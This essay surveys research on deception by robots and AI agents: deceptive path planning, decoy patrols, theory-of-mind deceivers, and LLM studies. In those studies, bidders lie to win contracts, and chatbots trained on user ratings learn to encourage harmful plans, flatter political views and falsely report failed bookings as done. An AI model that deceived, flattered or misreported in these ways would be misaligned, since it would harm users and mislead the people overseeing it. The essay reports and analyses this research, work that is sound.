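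They assume that the observer expects the robot to move efficiently. Any movement that would be wasteful if the robot were heading for a certain goal then counts as evidence against that goal. The waste is:

extra cost = cost of the path so far + cheapest cost from here to the goal − cheapest cost from the start to the goal

The observer's belief in each goal is then:

P(goal | path) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−*b* × extra cost)

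P(goal) is how likely the observer thought the goal was before the robot moved. The number *b* measures how strictly the observer expects the robot to move efficiently. An observer with a low *b* expects robots to wander a bit, and so treats a small detour as weaker evidence than an observer with a high *b* would. Dragan and colleagues leave *b* out of their formula, which amounts to setting it to 1.

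Suppose the observer considers two goals equally likely, and the robot has taken the lowest-cost route towards the decoy. The route's extra cost is 0 for the decoy and 4 for the true goal. With *b* = 1, the weights are exp(0) = 1 and exp(−4) = 0.018, so the observer assigns the decoy a probability of 98 percent. With *b* = 0.25, the second weight is exp(−1) = 0.37, and the decoy's probability falls to 73 percent.

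Because the robot must eventually reach its true goal, the detour adds the same extra cost to its own path. For the observer to be 90 percent confident in the false goal, that extra cost has to be ln 9 / *b*, or about 2.2 / *b*.

| *b* | Belief in the decoy after a detour of 4 | Detour needed for 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 4.4 |
| 0.25 | 73% | 8.8 |

A robot that gets *b* wrong either fails to convince the observer or wastes effort. If it assumes that *b* is 1 when it is really 0.25, it will turn towards the true goal after a detour of 2.2, when the observer is 63 percent convinced rather than the 90 percent it expected. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will take a detour of 8.8 when 2.2 would have been enough.

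How much this matters depends on what the observer has to believe. Masters and Sardina (2017) use a weaker standard in their work on deceptive path planning, counting a step as deceptive if the true goal does not stand out as the most likely one. With two equally likely goals, any path that is more wasteful for the true goal than for the other meets that standard for any *b* above zero. So if a guard has to pick one door to watch and has no prior suspicion, the robot hardly needs to know *b*.

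The robot does need to know *b* if the guard already suspects the right door. If he starts out 80 percent sure of the true goal, bringing him to even odds takes a detour of ln 4 / *b*, which is 1.4 when *b* is 1 and 5.5 when *b* is 0.25. The robot also needs to know how strongly he suspects that door, which the formula takes as given.

Later planners use the same kind of observer. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025), in which the observer can interfere with the robot, includes a parameter for how much inefficiency the observer expects. A high value means a tolerant observer, the opposite of a high *b*.

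### Do the paths fool people?

Dragan and colleagues first asked six people and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths for a simple robot on a screen. About two thirds of the six people's paths exaggerated the movement towards a decoy, 14 percent switched back and forth between goals, and about 5 percent stayed ambiguous until late. According to the formula, exaggeration keeps the probability of the true goal lower than the other two strategies do, which could explain why it was the most common.

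To plan its path, the robot starts with a straight line to the goal and gradually bends it to minimise the probability of the true goal over the whole journey. The result looks like one of the exaggerated paths that people drew.

The researchers then showed 234 people online a clip of the robot moving, cut off partway, and asked which goal the robot was heading for. The planned path, the animator's path and one of the participants' paths all fooled significantly more people than a straight line did. The planned path did about as well as the animator's, so the formula lets a robot deceive without an animator's help. Near the end, however, 65 percent of the people who saw the planned path named the right goal, while the participant's path, which hovered around the decoy, fooled people for longer.

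In a further test with 313 people, exaggeration worked best, followed by ambiguity and then switching. The ambiguous path did better than the formula predicted. Many people were confident that the robot was heading for one goal or the other even though it was moving straight down the middle. The formula cannot represent someone who sees a definite intention in neutral evidence.

The method also worked when 120 people watched a robot arm with seven joints reach for one of two bottles. Those it fooled often said that the first movement would have been inefficient if the arm were reaching for the other bottle, which is the reasoning the formula assumes. But a few people guessed correctly from the start because they had mistaken ideas about how the arm could bend. They also judged efficiency, but their idea of an efficient movement differed from the one in the robot's model.

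The robot therefore assumes one fixed kind of observer, which people only roughly match. We can't tell from the experiments how much a model of the individual would add. Each person saw a single clip, so we don't know how much *b* varies between people, and the robot never adapted its path to the viewer.

### Observers who learn

Exaggeration has a weakness when the robot uses it more than once. If there are two bottles and the robot always feints towards the wrong one, a person who notices can pick the other. Such a person in effect has a negative *b*, because every sign that the robot wants the left bottle makes them surer that it wants the right one.

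People may start to distrust a robot after a single deception. In another of Dragan and colleagues' studies, twelve people tried to grab whichever bottle a robot arm was reaching for. After it tricked them once, they rated it as less trustworthy and a better opponent. But five of them didn't think the deception was intentional, and three of those five attributed it to the arm's mechanics. They might well have fallen for it again.

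When the researchers made the robot deceive the same people repeatedly, exaggeration stopped working. They also used game theory to work out that, if the person can either trust the motion or bet against it, the robot should choose at random, pointing to the decoy half the time and to the true goal the other half. The motion then carries no information, so the person can only guess. This strategy requires no model of the person, and nobody can exploit it. But it gives up the chance to beat a trusting person every time, so a robot that could tell trusting people from suspicious ones would do better.

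Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, study an observer that learns. One of their examples is a truck that carries cash through a city while thieves study its routes. The observer is a neural network first trained on honest paths. On each trip, it predicts the destination from the first part of the route. After the trip, it receives the full route and the true destination, and updates itself. The truck's planner sees the probability that the observer gave to each destination.

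Cao and colleagues argue that a planner that only adjusts its route after every trip to counter the observer's latest predictions stays permanently behind, because the observer has learned something new by the time the planner adapts. Their method, Deceptive Meta Planning, adds a slower kind of learning. After a batch of trips, the planner reviews how the observer changed in response to each route and chooses a new starting strategy from which it can adapt quickly to the changes it expects next. In simulated grid worlds, earlier deceptive planners got much worse as the observer learned, while this one kept deceiving it with routes of competitive efficiency.

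Unlike the squirrel robot and Dragan's arm, this planner adapts to the individual observer it faces. It has no explicit description of what the observer believes, because its knowledge of the observer is built into its strategy. It also receives the observer's probability estimates after each trip. Real thieves would not give a truck company that information, just as a real pursuer would not answer questions about its sensors. A truck that learned only whether the thieves had turned up in the right place would have much less to learn from.

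### Shills in a crowd of robots

Robots that coordinate by watching each other move can also be misled by impostors in the group. In *Wolves in Sheep's Clothing*, Pettinati, Arkin and Krishnan simulated robots that follow a crowd and planted impostors among them. The impostors are shills, a term for a con artist's accomplices who pose as members of the public.

The marks follow a rule based on a sociological theory of crowds, in which people join in once they have seen enough others do so. Each mark wanders and counts the fast-moving robots that are within a certain distance and aren't hidden behind an obstacle. When the count reaches the mark's personal threshold, the mark moves towards those robots. If the count drops below the threshold, the mark goes back to wandering.

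Only the leader of the deceiving team knows the destination. The shills wander among the marks until the leader signals and sets off, then follow it at speed while staying close to the other fast-moving robots. The marks can't tell a shill from one of their own, so each shill adds one to the count.

Groups in which every mark had a threshold of 1 or 2 were easy to mislead. The leader alone usually brought nearly all of the marks to the destination, 200 metres away, and adding shills made no significant difference. Pettinati and colleagues then tried twelve marks with thresholds from 1 to 7. On open ground, the median share that arrived was zero with no shills, 42 percent with one and 100 percent with two.

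The thresholds suggest why two shills were enough. Only one of the twelve marks had a threshold of 1, so without shills, the group could follow only if that mark saw the leader and others then saw both of them. This could have started a chain reaction that moved the whole group, but marks have a limited view and the chain evidently tended to break. A leader and two shills make three fast-moving robots, enough to move five marks at once. Those five bring the total to eight, and no mark has a threshold above seven.

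When a large obstacle stood in the way, the shills often lost sight of the leader, and the whole group stalled behind the obstacle. The shills also failed if they were too strongly attracted to other fast-moving robots, because the pull of the marks behind them cancelled out the pull of the leader ahead.

The shills exploit a rule that all the marks share. They don't model individual marks, and they behave the same way whatever the thresholds of the marks around them. Pettinati and colleagues suggest that shills could do better by observing and modelling the marks, but note that any extra behaviour makes a shill look less like a mark, and so makes the trick easier to spot. Acting on a model of the mark could therefore make the mark less susceptible.

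Arkin's laboratory later designed robots that protect the marks. These guards treat every other robot as a possible victim instead of trying to identify the shills. When enough of the other robots start moving fast, each guard estimates the group's direction, assumes that the group will continue in a straight line and drives to a point ahead of it. There the guards form a barrier that repels the marks and lets the leader and shills through. In simulations with four marks, all of them reached the leader's destination when there were no guards. The share fell to 52 percent with one guard, 14 percent with three and 2 percent with five.

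The guards also rely on fixed assumptions. The designers programmed the marks to flee from the guards, and the straight-line prediction works only if the leader keeps a fairly straight course. When the leader's path was twice as erratic, 25 percent of the marks got past five guards. A leader that knew how the guards made their predictions could zigzag to defeat them.

### Patrols that look larger than they are

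Patrolling robots can use their movements to seem more numerous. In Talmor and Agmon's *On the Power and Limitations of Deception in Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* (2017), robots circle a perimeter while an adversary looks for the best place to break in. The adversary sees only one stretch of the perimeter, called the window, so the robots can crowd together there and spread out elsewhere.

A patrol can't look larger than it is for long if all its robots circle in one direction at a constant speed. Suppose ten robots patrol a perimeter of 100 segments, moving one segment per time step, and the adversary sees a window of 20 segments. The robots would normally be ten segments apart. To look like 20 robots, they have to be five apart in the window, which puts four in view and leaves six out of sight. Every five steps, one robot leaves the window and another has to enter at the other end.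 A robot that has just left needs 80 steps to return, and in that time 16 robots have to enter. Only six are available, so a gap soon appears.

The robots can close the gap by speeding up where the adversary can't see them. In this example they would have to travel about 2.7 times as fast. Talmor and Agmon also found a solution that doesn't require extra speed. Many patrols turn round at random to be less predictable, so a robot that leaves the window may soon come back in at the same end. A few robots stay just outside each end and copy the movements of those inside. If the random turns carry the group too far in one direction, the robots change the next part of the sequence to bring the group back into position.

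This can go on forever, but the apparent number of robots is always less than double the real number. With the figures above, ten robots could appear to be 16. The edited turns match the original random pattern only in their average rate, so an adversary who ran finer statistical tests might notice the difference.

The other method is to add scarecrows, robots that look real but have no sensors. If six of ten robots are real and the patrol turns at random, the true chance of detecting an intruder is on average six tenths of what the adversary expects. An adversary who calculates a 50 percent risk at the weakest point faces an average risk of 30 percent. Scarecrows might also persuade an adversary to stay away, but the analysis leaves this out because its adversary always attacks.

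Talmor and Agmon assume one fixed kind of adversary, who is perfectly rational. In the window version, they also assume that the robots know the exact limits of the adversary's view. In a random patrol, scarecrows lower the chance of detection by the same proportion everywhere, so the weakest points stay where they were. An adversary who found out that some of the robots were fake, but not which ones, would still break in at the same places.

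## Planners and language models that reason about others' beliefs

The robot squirrel's competitor and the robots that followed shills believed what they saw. A suspicious target is easier to mislead with a true signal, such as the order-3 robot's real tracks, so the right signal depends on how suspicious the target is.

### When the mark suspects a trick

Suppose a robot hides in one of two corridors, and a seeker has time to search only one. The robot can leave tracks to either corridor. A naive seeker follows the tracks and a suspicious seeker goes the other way. If *p* is the chance that the seeker is naive, the robot escapes with probability *p* when it leaves false tracks and 1 − *p* when it leaves true ones. If it leaves no tracks, the seeker has to guess and the robot escapes half the time. False tracks are therefore the best choice only if *p* is above one half. Below that, the robot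 should leave true tracks.

The robot can improve its estimate of *p* by watching the seeker. Say it starts at 0.6. It also knows that seekers aren't quite consistent, so that a naive one follows tracks 90 percent of the time and a suspicious one 20 percent. If it sees the seeker follow some tracks, Bayes' rule gives:

P(naive | followed) = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.54 / 0.62 ≈ 0.87

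If the seeker goes the other way instead, *p* falls to 0.06 / 0.38, or about 0.16, and the robot should leave true tracks next time. (With seekers this inconsistent, the break-even value of *p* is 3/7 rather than one half, which doesn't change either decision.)

The same numbers give the value of the partner model.

| What the robot knows | What it does | Chance of escape |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent of seekers are naive | Always lays false tracks | 62% |
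| What this seeker did once before | False tracks if it followed, true tracks if not | 76% |
| Whether this seeker is naive | False tracks if naive, true tracks if suspicious | 86% |

One observation is worth 14 points and certainty is worth 24. In Wagner and Arkin's simulation, a hider that could leave tracks, heat and sound together would not have needed a model. Here, any signal that fools a naive seeker helps a suspicious one, so combining signals doesn't work.

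The calculation assumes that the seeker doesn't change, but one that followed false tracks and found an empty corridor might well become suspicious.

*Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) presents a program that faces a similar choice in conversation. A deceiver called Donald wants an interrogator called Ivan to reach a false conclusion. For example, Donald is selling an unsafe car, and Ivan believes that any recently serviced car is safe. When Ivan asks whether the car was recently serviced, Donald simulates what Ivan would conclude from each possible answer and finds that only "yes" leads to "the car is safe". Donald then estimates the chance that the lie will work by multiplying values for Ivan's trust, Donald's skill at reading that trust, and Donald's confidence in its model of Ivan.

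In their worked example, the estimate is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.26. A reckless Donald lies if the estimate is at least 0.25. A cautious Donald lies only if it is at least 0.75, and otherwise tells the truth. A credulous Ivan believes an answer if its trust is at least 0.25, while a sceptical Ivan requires 0.75. Below its threshold, either version of Ivan believes the opposite of what Donald says. With trust at 0.4, the four pairings have the following results.

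| | Credulous Ivan | Sceptical Ivan |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless Donald lies | Ivan believes the lie | Ivan works out the truth |
| Cautious Donald tells the truth | Ivan learns the truth | Ivan reaches the false conclusion |

This case resembles the corridor game, except that the cautious Donald fools the sceptic by accident, which Sarkadi and colleagues call unintended deception. It happens because Donald's formula treats distrust as making a lie less likely to work, when the sceptic in fact believes the opposite of whatever Donald says. A deceiver that understood this would tell the sceptic the truth on purpose, but Sarkadi and colleagues say this would take a higher order of theory of mind than they gave Donald.

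They also hold that Donald must have a model of Ivan's mind for the result to count as deception. Without one, they argue, Ivan's false belief might come from a random action of Donald's. Under that definition, too, we can't measure how much the model adds. They supply the trust, skill and confidence figures themselves, so Donald never has to estimate Ivan's trust from Ivan's actions.

### Beliefs about beliefs

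The standard way to plan under uncertainty is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent can't see the full state of the world, so it assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities after every observation, and picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward. Other agents appear in a POMDP only as noise in the environment.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extended this to interactive POMDPs, or I-POMDPs. Here the agent is also uncertain about the other agents' preferences, abilities and beliefs. In the corridor game, the robot would have beliefs about the building and about what kind of seeker it faces. After each move by the seeker, it updates its beliefs about the seeker by the rule used above:

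new belief in a type ∝ old belief in that type × P(observed move | that type)

It also works out how the seeker's beliefs have changed. Unlike the simple corridor game, an I-POMDP can therefore represent a seeker that becomes suspicious after finding an empty corridor.

Planners limit the nesting of beliefs to a fixed depth, with an order-0 agent at the bottom, to keep the problem computable. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes experiments by de Weerd and colleagues in which artificial reasoners played games such as repeated rock-paper-scissors against each other. Reasoning deeper than the second level brought no significant benefit in these games.

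An I-POMDP can give an agent preferences about other agents' beliefs, but according to *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014), usually only the physical state matters. The hiding robot's goal is to escape, and the seeker's false belief is only a means to it. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison and colleagues (2022) instead rewarded agents directly for causing false beliefs. Their game, Rescue the General, makes players cooperate with teammates they can't identify while hiding who they are. One set of agents learned from the game's ordinary rewards. Another also earned a reward for deceptive actions, based on how those actions should change a Bayesian observer's beliefs. The extra reward made agents better at both deception and the game. Because that reward relied on a general model of how observers reason, the improvement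 doesn't show that the agents learned who was easier to fool.

### Posing as a simpler agent

A planner that reasons about others' beliefs to a fixed depth can't represent an agent that reasons more deeply than it expects. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) shows how a deceiver can exploit this limit and how its target can resist without understanding the deception.

Alon and colleagues' main example is an ultimatum game that lasts twelve rounds. In each round, a sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money that way, and if it refuses, both get nothing. The receiver is an order-1 agent, so it assumes that senders don't model it. (Alon and colleagues number the orders from −1, so they call this receiver level 0.) It expects either a threshold sender, which starts low and raises its offer after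 refusals until it reaches a limit, or a random sender, which is equally likely to offer any amount. The receiver should refuse a threshold sender's early offers to get higher ones later. It should accept whatever a random sender offers, because refusing doesn't raise that sender's later offers.

An order-2 sender can deceive the receiver by posing as a random sender. It opens with a high offer, which a threshold sender would almost never make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver doesn't change its mind, because a random sender is as likely to produce this sequence as any other, and a threshold sender would not start high and then drop. In the simulations, the sender kept between 40 and 70 percent more than the receiver expected.

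This deception depends heavily on the sender's model of the receiver. The sender has to know which kinds of sender the receiver considers possible, and which of those the receiver cannot influence. A deceptive sender that only made low offers would look like a threshold sender, and the receiver would refuse them. The simulation guarantees that the sender's model is correct, but a real sender might meet a receiver that rejects insulting offers no matter what kind of sender it thinks made them.

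The receiver can notice that something is wrong even though it can't work out what the sender is doing. A random sender is equally likely to make any exact sequence of offers, but very few sequences are consistently low. The probability that it would make eleven offers in a row of 0.2 or less is (3/11)¹¹, which is under one in a million. Alon and colleagues add an alarm that compares the behaviour the receiver sees with the behaviour it expects. When the mismatch is too large, the receiver stops relying on its model of the sender and switches to a defensive policy, such as refusing offers even when this lowers its own reward. The threat of refusal gives the sender a reason to be less greedy. In simulations, the alarm reduced the exploitation of receivers and made outcomes more equal.

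A sender that reasons even more deeply could model the alarm and stay just below its threshold, though this would limit how much the sender could take. An oversensitive alarm also signals deception where there is none. Alon and colleagues suggest that something like this may underlie conspiratorial thinking in people.

### When deception pays in a population

Researchers use evolutionary game theory to study whether deceivers would survive in a population where agents copy whoever is doing well. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, a few agents with a different strategy can't displace it. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026) cites an earlier result by Sarkadi and Lewis that deception is stable only when agents care about doing better than others, rather than only about their own payoffs.

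Song and colleagues use a version of the game in which payoffs are relative, so one side's gain is always the other's loss. Players are deceivers, truth-tellers, or investigators, who are honest themselves and pay to check what others say. With the usual settings, a truth-teller gains 0.25 from an investigator, because the investigator has paid for an unnecessary check. The other payoffs depend on the cost of deceiving.

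| Cost of deceiving | Deceiver against truth-teller | Deceiver against investigator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.40 | +0.15 | Deceivers beat both |
| 0.4 | +0.10 | −0.15 | Each strategy beats one and loses to one |
| 0.6 | −0.10 | −0.35 | Truth-tellers beat both |

At the middle cost, the three strategies replace one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Truth-tellers do better than investigators and replace them. Deceivers can then exploit the truth-tellers, and the deceivers' success makes investigation worthwhile again. Song and colleagues found these cycles in simulated populations of 900 agents, whether the agents interacted with everyone or only with neighbours in a network.

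They then added agents that never change strategy. Committed truth-tellers increased deception, because deceivers could always exploit them. On a square grid, when 13 percent of the population were committed truth-tellers, about 85 percent of the remaining agents became deceivers. Committed investigators had the opposite effect. When they made up 29 percent of the grid, about 66 percent of the remaining agents told the truth. Both effects peaked at these percentages and weakened above them.

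The model's "exposure penalty" can reduce a deceiver's loss. The formula multiplies a deceiver's result against an investigator by one minus the penalty. At the middle cost that result is a loss, so a penalty of 0.4 shrinks the loss from 0.15 to 0.09. This could explain why the simulations with a larger penalty didn't settle on truth-telling, and it makes those simulations poor evidence about real punishment.

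None of these agents models its partner, so a deceiver can't tell an investigator from a truth-teller and lies to everyone. We can use the payoffs to estimate the value of telling them apart. Suppose the other agents are 60 percent truth-tellers and 40 percent investigators, and deceiving lowers an agent's payoff by 0.4. An agent that always deceives breaks even, one that never deceives averages 0.10 per meeting, and one that deceives only truth-tellers averages 0.16. A partner model therefore adds 0.06 per meeting over the best fixed strategy, before subtracting the resources needed to build it.

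Deception may also push agents to model each other better. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (Sarkadi, 2023) uses another evolutionary game to show that deception can cause higher orders of reasoning to emerge. Agents that can outreason deceivers do well, which favours deceivers that reason more deeply.

The difference between absolute and relative payoffs also limits Alon and colleagues' defence, which Song and colleagues say can work only if the deceiver cares about its own payoff. In the ultimatum game, a refusal leaves both sides with nothing, so a sender that wants money has good reason to avoid one. A sender that only wants to be ahead gets no advantage from either a refusal or a fair split, so the threat of refusal gives it no reason to make a fair offer.

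### From false-belief tests to deception tests

Researchers have to infer from a language model's answers whether it tracks what others believe. Most tests are versions of the story in which Anne moves Sally's marble. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews the results. GPT-4 matched people on published false-belief tasks, but its training data probably included those tasks. When Kosinski had an assistant write forty new tasks, GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

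Ullman showed that such results could be fragile in the older GPT-3.5. In one classic task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and expects it to contain chocolate. GPT-3.5 passed tasks like this, but often failed after a small change, such as making the bag transparent so that the person can see the popcorn. Pi and colleagues later traced many of these errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of the physical world. Many of the errors disappeared when the prompt stated that people can see through a transparent bag.

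Hagendorff tested language models on deception in 2024, in work that Keller and Eisenmann also discuss. In one scenario, a burglar asks which of two rooms contains an expensive item. GPT-4 chose the deceptive answer about 99 percent of the time in simple scenarios like this. In a harder version, the burglar expects a lie, so pointing to the right room misleads him. GPT-4 did this about 71 percent of the time when it reasoned step by step.

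GPT-4's 71 percent in the harder version is better evidence of a partner model than its 99 percent in the simple one. A model that always pointed to the wrong room would score 100 percent in the simple version without representing the burglar's beliefs, but zero in the harder version, where guessing would score 50 percent. GPT-4 therefore changed its answer to suit the burglar at least some of the time. But the prompt stated what the burglar expected, and the burglar existed only in the prompt, so the test didn't measure whether GPT-4 could spot or fool a suspicious person.

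### Bidders who lie to win

More recent experiments let models deceive each other over several turns. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), six leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, competed for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private description of what it could really do. GPT-4o played the client, which saw only the bidders' statements and couldn't check them. A separate GPT-4o auditor saw everything and counted false claims.

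The models made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 percent of sessions with a single round of bids, even when their instructions did not mention deception. Ying and colleagues then let each bidder review a session and rewrite its instructions. Qwen's share of wins rose from 8 to 44 percent, and GPT-5's from 6 to 48 percent. The share of deceptive statements to the client also rose for both models.

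The researchers also examined the bidders' reflections. With no guidance towards honesty or deception, Gemini chose deception in 80 percent of turns and Qwen in 60 percent. These figures measure how often the models chose a deceptive strategy, not how many of their statements were false, but they suggest that many of the falsehoods were deliberate. The bidders' self-assessments also suggest this, because they acknowledged all the deception the auditor had found.

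A bidder can know that its claim is false without knowing anything about who will believe it. The client was always the same model and could never check a claim. Strategies that bidders developed in one scenario transferred well to nine others, and when the reflection step encouraged deception, Gemini and Qwen won all nine. Ying and colleagues call deception a skill that doesn't depend on context. This transfer is what we would expect if the models had learned to overstate their abilities to any client who can't check, which requires no estimate of how gullible a particular client is.

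Ying and colleagues also report that honest strategies transferred less well, with Qwen winning 67 percent of the new scenarios. This comparison is less reliable than it appears because the bidders guided towards honesty were evidently not very honest. Under that guidance, Gemini and Kimi averaged more than five distinct deceptive claims per session, compared with fewer than four without it. The researchers interpret the increase as the extra rhetoric that honesty requires, but their measure counts deceptive claims.

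### Telling a model to consider the other side

If models normally use generic lies, telling them to think about their target might make them adapt. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) tested this with two characters in a virtual room. One of two boxes contains money, and only the first character, the subject, knows which. Over ten rounds, both characters move, look around and make facial expressions, and in every third round they also talk. The second character, the participant, opens whichever box it is closer to at the end.

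In the competitive trials, the subject wants the participant to open the empty box. In some trials, the subject is told to act on its own preferences without considering how the participant will interpret its behaviour. In others, it is told to represent the participant's beliefs and try to influence them. Yan and colleagues expected subjects given the first instruction to walk up to the money and reveal its location, and those given the second to mislead the participant.

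None of the eleven vision-language models, which process images as well as text, behaved reliably in this way. The instruction to model the participant made no consistent difference. Most couldn't give coherent signals by moving and looking, and when one did, the participant didn't act on them. All eleven were open models with at most 15 billion parameters. The leading systems are much larger and may not fail in the same way.

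Only PCM-LLM, a hybrid program with a purpose-built theory-of-mind module, responded to the instruction. Yan and colleagues scored how often the participant's choice matched the subject's movements and gaze, from 1 (always) to −1 (never). PCM-LLM scored 0.90 when the subject ignored the participant's beliefs and −0.44 when it tried to influence them. They interpret the negative score as a sign of successful deception.

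Their other measures complicate this. A subject that misled the participant through its movement and gaze would have walked and looked towards the empty box. But PCM-LLM's subject still moved mainly towards the money, and the score for how far its gaze pointed there fell only from 1.00 to 0.74, so the participant was going against signals that were mostly true. The subject's words or expressions may have misled the participant, or the participant may have expected a trick, like the suspicious seeker, but the scores don't show which.

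### Separating generic lies from tailored ones

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, suggest a way to tell whether a deceiver is responding to its target's beliefs. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then runs out to play, may be trying to make its owner believe it needs the toilet, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. Smith and colleagues call this learned behaviour conditioned deception. In tactical deception, the deceiver acts because of the effect it will have on the target's mind, and would act differently if it thought the target believed something else.

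A similar test of the bidders would change only the client. One client might believe the bidders' claims, another might ask for references, and a third might assume that confident bidders are hiding something. A model that can tell only generic lies would send all three much the same bid.

Different bids alone would not show that there is a partner model, though. Smith and colleagues mention a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. It treats people differently, but probably without representing what Alice believes. The experimenter should therefore convey each client's attitude in several ways, preferably through the client's behaviour rather than a label such as "sceptical". Changing only the client's name should not change the bids.

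The next step would be to send each client the bids meant for the others as well. Suppose honest bids win 30 percent of contracts, while deceptive bids win 55 percent when sent to the wrong client and 70 percent when sent to the right one. Lying in general would then raise the win rate by 25 percentage points, and tailoring the lie to the client would add another 15. The transfer results in the bidding experiment provide some evidence about the effect of lying in general, but none about the effect of tailoring. Models trained on users' approval are better for studying tailoring, since some of them have learned to treat users differently.

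Exchanging the bids also avoids a problem that Smith and colleagues raise about many deception tests. Researchers often give a model a fictional situation that encourages it to lie, so it is unclear whether the model is trying to deceive anybody or only playing a part. This matters a great deal for judging the model's motives but less here, because a model that is only playing a part can still fit its lies to the listener just as well.

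### Detecting deceivers by modelling them

Defenders can also use theory of mind. Much of this work uses hidden-role games such as Werewolf and Avalon, in which some players must lie about which side they are on. In the version of Avalon that Saad and colleagues use, two Evil players know everyone's role, while three Good players know only their own. Small teams go on quests, and an Evil team member can secretly make a quest fail. After each quest, the players discuss who is to blame.

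Saad and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to play a Good investigator. For each other player, it explains the evidence first as if the player were Good and then as if the player were Evil. It then rates its suspicion and records what the player seems to believe. For strong suspects, it also infers what they want the investigator to believe. In one game, a player deflected an accusation after a failed quest, and the investigator inferred that the player was counting on the ambiguity to delay a verdict.

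They tested it on 25 games it had not seen during training.

| Detector | Games in which it named exactly the two Evil players |
|---|---|
| Best trained version of Qwen3-8B | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B without training | 6 or 12, depending on the prompt |
| Expected from guessing | About 4 |

A small model with the right training can therefore match a much larger one at this task. The results don't show how much the nested beliefs contributed, because all the trained versions learned to write them. The best version also learned to label each player's tactic, such as cherry-picking or a reverse accusation, and this may have helped just as much.

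The Evil players in these games were also fairly generic. Language models wrote their lines to fit one of 37 tactics and a fixed level of skill. The tactics changed during the game in response to things like the risk of exposure, but the players didn't try to find this particular investigator's weaknesses.

The detectors were less accurate against people. In 20 recorded games with human players, the best detector from the first test identified exactly the right pair in seven. The untrained model did so in four with the same prompt and eight with the other. Training improved the model's round-by-round judgments in every version, so some of what it learned carried over. The human games also had more players and special roles, so we can't attribute the whole drop to human liars being better at adapting to their listeners.

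These scores and the bidding results don't show whether agents are better at deceiving or at detecting deception, because the targets in the two experiments had very different information. The client in the bidding experiment had only the bidders' statements. The Avalon investigator also saw the votes and quest results, and could compare them with each player's story. A client with access to bidders' past work might have been much harder to fool.

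Saad and colleagues have published their detector and its training data. They argue that the investigator's written reasoning doesn't teach anyone to deceive, because none of it takes an Evil player's point of view. But it describes in detail what makes this investigator suspicious, so a deceiver that studied it would have a ready-made partner model and could reason one order above the detector.

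## Chatbots that learn which users can be manipulated

A chatbot can learn to pick out susceptible people even if nobody has told it to deceive anyone. Companies are increasingly interested in training chatbots on their users' reactions, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply. If some users approve of replies that harm them, this training rewards the chatbot for identifying those users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this happening with simulated users.

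### Training on thumbs up

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to a fresh set of simulated users. A second language model took each user's point of view and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. Out of every 160 conversations, the researchers counted the ten rated highest as thumbs up and the ten rated lowest as thumbs down. They used these as good and bad examples and ignored the rest.

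They then updated the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO can learn from single replies labelled good or bad, such as those with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, whereas many methods of training on human preferences need two replies to the same message and a label for the better one. It makes the chatbot more likely to give replies like the good examples and less likely to give replies like the bad ones. The updated chatbot talked to new users, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

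The chatbot can learn to manipulate users in this loop without being instructed to. Its wording varies at random, so it occasionally says something slightly more harmful than usual, and if users rate that highly, the next version says it more often. Williams and colleagues expected the safety training to hinder this, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on.

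### Four settings

In the therapy setting, users described a temptation such as gambling, theft or drugs, and gave good ratings to replies that supported it. The chatbot learned to encourage these users. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets, was thinking of selling medicine from work to buy more, and the trained chatbot called the plan clever.

In the booking setting, users ask the chatbot to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool returns an error that they can't see. Users tend to rate the chatbot badly if it mentions the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk users out of the booking, for instance by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

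The users who ask for advice on actions are undecided about something risky, such as trying online gambling. The simulation gives them a good experience if they go ahead, which can raise their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the risk. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic.

In the politics setting, the chatbot learned to infer users' opinions from their questions and agree strongly, however extreme those opinions were. Real people also seem to reward agreement. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people who talked to AI assistants preferred those that shared their opinions and found them more trustworthy.

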